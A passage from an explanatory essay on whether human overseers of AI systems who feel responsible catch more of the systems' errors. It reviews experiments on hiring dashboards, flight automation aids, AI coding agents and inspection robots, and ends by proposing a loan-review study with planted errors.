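| Refuses everybody | Undefined (0 ÷ 0) |

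An officer who checks carefully and then agrees with the drafts scores the same as one who never checks, so a researcher needs records of whether officers opened the files. She also needs to know which decisions were right, to tell an officer who corrects errors from one who misclicks. Douer and Meyer examined their participants' accuracy separately and so found that the weak sorters' extra contribution was harmful. A bank that calculated only the score and rewarded officers for raising it would encourage them to override correct drafts.

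The score also measures only one of the things people may mean by a person's contribution. In the baker's case, the officer could have stopped the refusal by clicking "reject". Douer and Meyer discuss an alternative, the counterfactual pivotality model, in which a person's responsibility is 1 ÷ (*N* + 1), where *N* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before her action made the difference. Nothing else had to change before the officer's action made the difference, so her responsibility is 1. If two officers had approved the draft and both would have had to reject it to stop the refusal, each would have a responsibility of one half.

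Under the Responsibility Quantification model, by contrast, an officer who signs everything contributes nothing. Douer and Meyer reject the pivotality model for their purpose because it applies to a known outcome, while a system's designers need an average over uncertain future events. This is a good reason for designers, but in a study of felt responsibility, the choice of model can reverse the conclusion. The officer who rated her responsibility at 6 out of 7 seems to have overestimated it if we measure her unique influence over many cases, but not if we measure what she could have changed for the baker.

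Neither number shows whether she is to blame. Douer and Meyer say they quantify causal responsibility, but also suggest that courts and regulators could use their measures to protect people from unjustified blame. Using the measures this way would be fair to the dairy operator, who had little to add, but too generous to a loan officer whose score is zero because she neglects to check.

Comparing the measured share with the theoretical one helps to tell these two people apart. The operator's theoretical share is zero. If the credit files contain information the system ignores, the officer's theoretical share is higher than her measured share, and the difference suggests that she left useful information unused. The theoretical calculation must count the files as information available to her even if she never opens them. Otherwise her theoretical share would also be close to zero, and her neglect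 would look like the right amount of trust.

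## Whether people who feel responsible oversee better

A bank that asks its loan officers how responsible they feel probably hopes that the officers with high ratings catch more of the system's mistakes. This assumes that feeling responsible leads officers to check more drafts, and that checking more drafts leads them to catch more mistakes. If the bank plans to improve oversight by telling officers that they are responsible, it also assumes that telling them makes them feel responsible.

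Any part of the chain can fail. An officer may feel responsible and still not open the credit file, because the system has been right for months or because she has only twenty seconds per application. Or she may open the file, read the applicant's income and overlook his date of birth. Researchers can't tell which of these happened from contribution scores, which measure only how far officers' decisions depart from the system's drafts. They have to measure the feeling, the checking and the errors separately, and few studies have measured all three.

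### Telling people that they are responsible

*Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) came close to testing the whole chain. Its 93 participants, mostly psychology students, played personnel managers. For each of two jobs, they had up to ten minutes to choose five of ten applicants using a dashboard that rated everyone's suitability. The dashboard made three planted errors per job, overrating two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrating one whose academic title it had failed to recognize. The ratings were on the opening screen, but participants could discover the errors only by opening the applicants' pages. The software logged which pages they opened and for how long.

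All three groups read a basic description of the dashboard, and two were given more information. One of these groups learned that European data protection law gives applicants a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions. The instructions also told this group that they were obligated to verify the dashboard's assessment, were responsible for the decision, and would answer questions about their reasoning afterwards. The other learned how the AI had calculated its ratings, that similar systems had made errors, and that it was therefore essential to check all relevant information before deciding.

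| Average | Basic description only | Told they were responsible | Warned about errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt responsibility (1–5) | 2.64 | 3.50 | 2.70 |
| Awareness of possible errors (1–5) | 3.00 | 3.00 | 4.03 |
| Detail pages visited, first job | 8.3 | 10.5 | 15.2 |
| Detail pages visited, second job | 8.4 | 9.9 | 14.8 |
| Correct choices out of 5, first job | 4.10 | 4.16 | 4.39 |
| Correct choices out of 5, second job | 4.46 | 4.19 | 4.39 |

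The participants who were told they were responsible reported feeling more responsible, but they did not check significantly more than the group with the basic description. The warned participants did check more. For the first job, they visited more pages about applicants' education, abilities and personality, and for the second, they read more of the applicants' conversations with a chatbot. Only four of the twelve comparisons at these two deeper levels were statistically significant, but the warned group had the higher average in all twelve. The warning seems to have changed what people looked at more than how long they worked, since the warned group did not spend longer on the applicants' pages overall. For the second job, the averages add up to 337 seconds for the warned group and 344 for the group with the basic description.

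People who visited more detail pages tended to make more correct choices, with correlations of .49 for the first job and .34 for the second. This doesn't prove that checking improved the choices, because a capable or conscientious person might both check more and choose better. The three groups did not differ significantly in correct choices, even though one of them had checked more.

For the first job, the warned group visited about seven more detail pages than the group with the basic description. Given the correlation of .49, the warned group would be expected to make about 0.25 more correct choices, and the actual difference was 0.29. A study would need roughly 150 people per group to detect such a small difference reliably, and this one had about 30. The task was also rather easy, since every group averaged more than four correct choices out of five.

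The small groups also make it hard to conclude that telling people they are responsible has no effect on checking. For the first job, the responsible group visited about two more detail pages than the group with the basic description, but the plausible range is from four fewer to eight more. An increase of eight pages would be larger than the warning's observed effect.

A more basic problem is that the item measuring felt responsibility asked participants whether they had checked the dashboard's assessment because they felt responsible for the decision under data protection law. Someone who felt very responsible but checked nothing would have to disagree, and so would someone who checked everything out of concern for the applicants and never thought about the law. Only one group had read about the law in the instructions, so its higher rating may partly reflect memory of that text. The rating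 is therefore weak evidence that the instruction changed how responsible people felt. If the instruction didn't change this, the study never tested whether feeling responsible leads to checking.

### What people have to answer for

Other research suggests that giving people responsibility can improve their oversight. In a flight simulation experiment that Skitka and colleagues published in 2000, participants showed less automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without adequate checking, when they were accountable for either their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) still recommends this finding to employers.

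Kupfer and colleagues suggest that their result differed because people perform better when they are responsible for how they decide, but not when they are responsible for the outcome. This explanation doesn't fit the two experiments well, because the hiring participants expected questions about their reasoning, which is part of how they decided, while overall performance and accuracy are closer to outcomes.

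The psychologist Philip Tetlock offers a more useful way to compare them. He told Beck (2017) that accountability almost always influences decisions, though not always for the better, and that its effects depend on who must answer to whom, for what and under what rules. Someone who has to answer for her accuracy must catch the machine's errors, but if she only has to explain why she chose five applicants, she can find respectable reasons in the CV keywords on the opening screen. Accountability can also lead people to conform to their audience's views. A loan officer whose manager dislikes delays may approve more drafts unread than one who answers to nobody.

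Another possibility is that the hiring participants all felt responsible already. Kupfer and colleagues note that people in experiments expect the researchers to evaluate them, which makes it hard to create a group that feels little responsibility.

Simply ordering people to verify also failed in a flight simulation. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment with 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. They kept a symbol on target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. An automated aid announced events that required a response, but it missed six events and gave six wrong instructions. Participants knew that the aid was imperfect and that the gauges and map, on the same screen, were always right.

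Some participants were told that they could verify the aid's instructions, and others were told that they had to. A third group also had to verify them, but was taught that people tend to rely too much on such aids, what kinds of error this causes and how to prevent them. On average, participants followed 3.8 of the six wrong instructions when verification was optional, 3.3 when it was compulsory, and 2.6 when they had also been taught about the errors. Only the third group did significantly better than the others. Adding the word "Verify" to every message or adding a second crew member made no difference. None of these measures reduced the number of events that participants missed because the aid had not announced them.

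Both experiments suggest that overseers need to know what can go wrong, as well as that they have a duty to check. They don't show that a sense of duty is useless, because participants in the flight simulation received the information in addition to an order to verify.

### Overseers who already feel responsible

Researchers can also look for people who already feel responsible, instead of trying to create the feeling. In another experiment in the NASA report, 80 students did the simulated flight task with or without the aid. Students with the aid responded correctly to more events overall (89 of 100, compared with 84), but they missed an average of 2.4 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, compared with 0.2 for students without it.

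Afterwards, the students with the aid rated how far it had allowed them to "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map. Those who agreed more had missed more unannounced events (a correlation of .44) and followed more wrong instructions (.66). The chain predicts this, but the students gave their ratings after the task, so they may have been describing only how much they had relied on the aid. Believing that the aid improved their accuracy correlated with errors almost as strongly (.44 and .59), and none of these figures shows whether responsibility mattered apart from trust.

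Expecting errors seems to have protected people here as well. Students who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions followed fewer of them (−.44). The report's summary gives the opposite result, that people who considered the aid most reliable made the fewest errors.

The best evidence that people who feel responsible oversee better comes from professional pilots. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights during which the automation sometimes failed. Making the pilots accountable did not significantly affect their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports the same pattern for students and commercial pilots.

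Here, the pilots who felt more accountable also double-checked more and made fewer errors. But the researchers found this pattern in a later analysis and had no control over who felt accountable. Temperament or training may lead careful pilots both to feel accountable and to double-check. If so, an airline could use the feeling to identify careful pilots, but would gain little by trying to strengthen it in the others.

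### Checking without catching the error

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tracked whether each check had any result. They asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In two, the agent's code had a defect that the built-in tests did not detect. Participants knew that these tests covered only basic functions. Before handing in the code, they could read and edit it, try it on their own examples or question the agent.

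In one task, the program was supposed to add up a member's charges, but it ignored refunds. A participant could find this defect by entering a charge and an equal refund, because the balance should have been zero but wasn't. Rerunning the supplied example or trying a cancelled charge would not reveal it.

The table shows how far participants got in the 71 tasks with a hidden defect and a usable result.

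| What the participant did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Made at least one check beyond the built-in tests | 65 |
| Checked something related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes, for a total of 28. They made at least one extra check in 92% of the tasks but fixed only 39% of the defects. Most failures came from checks that were too general, such as asking the agent to review its own work. In five tasks, participants had a result on their screens that revealed the defect but did not realize what it meant.

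In the second half of the session, after participants had seen how their first solutions performed, they fixed 51% of the hidden defects, up from 28%. They made extra checks as often as before, but more of those checks seem to have addressed the requirements, and participants were significantly more likely to recognize the defect. If the loan officers improved in the same way, a log that recorded only whether they opened the credit file would show no change.

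Skill mattered too. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners fixed 17%, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. An officer who feels very responsible but doesn't know how the system goes wrong may, like the beginners, correct few of its errors.

Dissanayake and colleagues asked participants to rate their confidence and how thoroughly they had checked, but not how responsible they felt. Confidence ratings gave almost no warning of missed defects. In 34 of the 43 tasks in which participants missed the defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Thoroughness ratings were more informative, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. Participants who rated themselves as more thorough than usual had generally spent longer on the task and run the code more often, but those who gave high ratings throughout were not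 significantly more thorough than those who gave low ones. Ratings of felt responsibility may have the same limitation, in which case a bank would learn more from a fall in one officer's ratings than from comparing two officers' ratings.

Even careful logs can fail to show a loss of attention. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) had 42 students look for defects in images of circuit boards. The images were blurred except for a small window that participants moved with the mouse, so the software recorded which areas they had seen. About half of the students worked alone. The others believed that a robot arm had inspected the boards first, and saw red marks around the defects it had found. The marks were correct for the first 240 images, but the robot missed five defects in the last 80.

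Both groups uncovered about 90% of each image and spent about the same time on it. Both agreed that they "felt responsible for the task", with no significant difference between them. Yet students who worked with the robot found an average of 3.3 of the five defects, while those who worked alone found 4.2 of the same five. Cymek and colleagues suspect that students who worked with the robot kept moving the window but paid less attention to what it showed. This would be a form of social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a shared task.

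If they are right, people can feel responsible, carry out every step of checking and still catch fewer errors. But the evidence is limited. The reported significance (p = .029) appears to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about .07. The groups also had different amounts of practice. By the last 80 images, students working alone had found dozens of unmarked defects, while those with the robot had never needed to find one, so the students with the robot may have been attentive but less skilled. With only about 20 people per group, the study could also have missed a moderate difference in felt responsibility.

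### Good results with little felt responsibility

The drone experiment by Faas and colleagues seems to contradict the idea that people who feel more responsible oversee better. Overseers who could choose only one action felt less responsible for the final crash than overseers with two, four or six, but they made better decisions on the nine flights before it. They also decided faster. Among the groups with two or more options, neither felt responsibility nor accuracy differed significantly.

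These decisions were more accurate because of how the experiment worked. On those nine flights, the AI never ruled out the right action, so an overseer with one option could fail only by rejecting it, which happened in about 3% of decisions in that group, or by running out of time. If the AI had ruled out the right action on some flights, an overseer with one option could not have chosen it. The experiment shows that an accurate machine can produce good results under an overseer who feels little responsibility, but not how felt responsibility affects the detection of errors, because the AI made none on these flights.

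Another problem is that high ratings alone don't show whether people had a real choice. Participants with a choice felt responsible for the last crash, which no action could have prevented. They had no way of knowing this, and their ratings presumably reflected the control they believed they had. A bank could produce the same result by giving its officers several buttons that all sent the same refusal.

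It is also unclear whether the one-option group shifted responsibility to the machine. According to the abstract, ratings of the system did not change with the number of options. The results section, however, reports a significant difference between the one-option and six-option groups, and says only that judgments "varied more" with one option. Ratings of the developer did not differ significantly. Participants may have moved responsibility to the system if its ratings rose, but if those ratings stayed the same, participants held themselves less responsible without holding anyone else more responsible.

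### Other reasons to check or not to check

People who oversee AI agents at work describe their checking mostly in terms of how much effort it takes and what is at stake. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 software developers, 12 of them from a single company. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. When they reviewed its output, many used shortcuts, such as treating the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done, or taking passed tests as proof that the code was correct. The second shortcut fails when the tests miss a defect.

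One developer checked everything: "I read every single line. I approve every single line." The developer did this because colleagues would rely on the developer's knowledge of the code when making decisions in meetings. That reason is closer to accountability than to a private feeling of responsibility. Another developer let agents "run wild" on prototypes meant only for demonstrations. Someone who feels fully responsible for a prototype may reasonably decide that it isn't worth an hour of checking, so a low rate of checking doesn't always mean low felt responsibility.

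The developers also did much of their oversight before the agent started. They listed files it must not delete, agreed on a plan with it and split large tasks into small ones that were easier to review. A study that logged only checks of finished work would miss this. An officer who persuades the bank to add the date of birth to the matching rule may prevent more errors than one who opens every file.

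People who accept responsibility are not necessarily ready to act. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* describes research on when drivers would take back control of a self-driving car. Respondents generally accepted responsibility, but their sense of agency had no significant influence on whether they intended to take over in an emergency. Those who trusted the car more were less likely to stay aware of the situation. The article suggests that many users may therefore feel encouraged to avoid their responsibility to intervene. The finding about agency doesn't establish this, because people can feel in control of a car without feeling obliged to watch it, and they may not do in an emergency what they said they would do in a survey.

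Checking a system's output may also make people feel responsible for the decision. *Understanding the AI responsibility gap* (Kares, 2025), a dissertation at Saarland University, reports three studies of people who hand over responsibility to AI systems. They covered software developers and graduate students working with language models, a simulated medical diagnosis, and an experiment that varied how trustworthy and how automated a system was. Kares concludes that people's sense of responsibility depends on how much control they think they have, how far they engage with the system's output and how much they trust it. If so, an officer who has spent five minutes on a file may feel responsible for the decision because she has worked on it. Felt responsibility would then be correlated with checking, but a campaign to make officers feel more responsible might not make them check.

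Motivation is only part of effective oversight. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) draws on a theory in which overseers need understanding, control, command of themselves (not being exhausted or drunk, for example) and the intention to do the job properly. Felt responsibility mainly affects the last of these. In the paper's workshops, psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check how an AI system had graded 82 test answers, about 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every test, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They wanted a clear account of their responsibilities, but also more insight into how the system made its decisions. Reminding them of their responsibility would not have given them that insight or more time.

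### A study that would test the chain

A better study would ask people how responsible they feel before they know the outcome, log what they check, and plant errors they can catch. Suppose a researcher recruits 300 people to review draft loan refusals in a simulation of the bank's software. Each person reviews six batches of 20, with two planted errors in each batch, such as a debt that belongs to somebody with the same name.

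Before each batch, participants rate a statement about duty, such as "It is up to me to find the errors in this batch." They learn nothing about their mistakes until the end, so the ratings can't be excuses for errors they know about. Each person gives six ratings, so the researcher can test whether people check more when they feel more responsible than usual. Rating the statement may make people more careful, so a randomly chosen third of participants never see it. Participants rate blame at the end, after learning what they missed.

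The researcher randomly varies two instructions. Half of the participants are told that they are responsible for the batch and will have to answer for its accuracy. Independently, half are told that the system confuses people with the same name and that the date of birth will reveal the mistake. This separates the effect of duty from the effect of information, which the hiring and flight experiments did not fully do.

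The log should record which information participants looked at, as well as whether they opened the file. To make this possible, the software could hide each piece of information until the participant clicks on it. Since people can look without noticing, the researcher could occasionally ask, after a decision, whether the two dates of birth matched.

To find out whether checking helps, the researcher also has to control who sees the information. For a random quarter of the drafts, the screen could show both dates of birth side by side without a click. If people catch many more errors on these drafts, seeing the dates helps. If they don't, the people who normally click on the dates may be catching more errors because they are more careful in general. The researcher can also vary the time limit between batches, since twenty seconds may be too short for any sense of duty to matter. And the researcher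 should count correct refusals that participants overturn, because someone who overturns every draft catches every planted error.

Testing each link separately is important because the effect of the whole chain is smaller than the effect of any one link. Suppose that felt duty correlates at .30 with checking, that checking correlates at .45 with catching errors, and that felt duty matters only through checking. Felt duty then correlates with catching errors at .30 × .45, or about .14. An instruction that raised felt duty as much as the hiring study's item suggests would correlate at about .32 with felt duty, and so at only about .04 with catching errors.

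| Relationship | Correlation | People needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| Checking and catching errors | .45 | 36 |
| Felt duty and checking | .30 | 85 |
| Felt duty and catching errors | .14 | 430 |
| Instruction and catching errors | .04 | More than 4,000 |

With these figures, 300 people would be more than enough to test each link but far too few to detect the instruction's effect on errors. Random error in the measures would increase the number of people needed for every test. A study that only compares how many errors people catch when they are or are not told that they are responsible will probably find no effect, even if every link holds.

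Measuring each step also helps to show where the chain broke:

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The responsibility instruction does not raise felt duty | People already felt responsible, or did not take the instruction seriously |
| Felt duty rises but checking does not | People lack time, trust the system, or don't think checking is worthwhile |
| Checking rises but people catch no more errors | They check the wrong things, or look without noticing |
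| People catch more errors without checking more | They pay closer attention, or check in ways the log misses |
| Information about errors increases checking but felt duty stays the same | People needed to know what to look for, not to feel more responsible |

A bank could run a similar study with its own officers, provided it removed the planted drafts before any refusal was sent and hid the duty ratings from the officers' managers. If managers could see them, an officer would have good reason to give herself a 7 every time.
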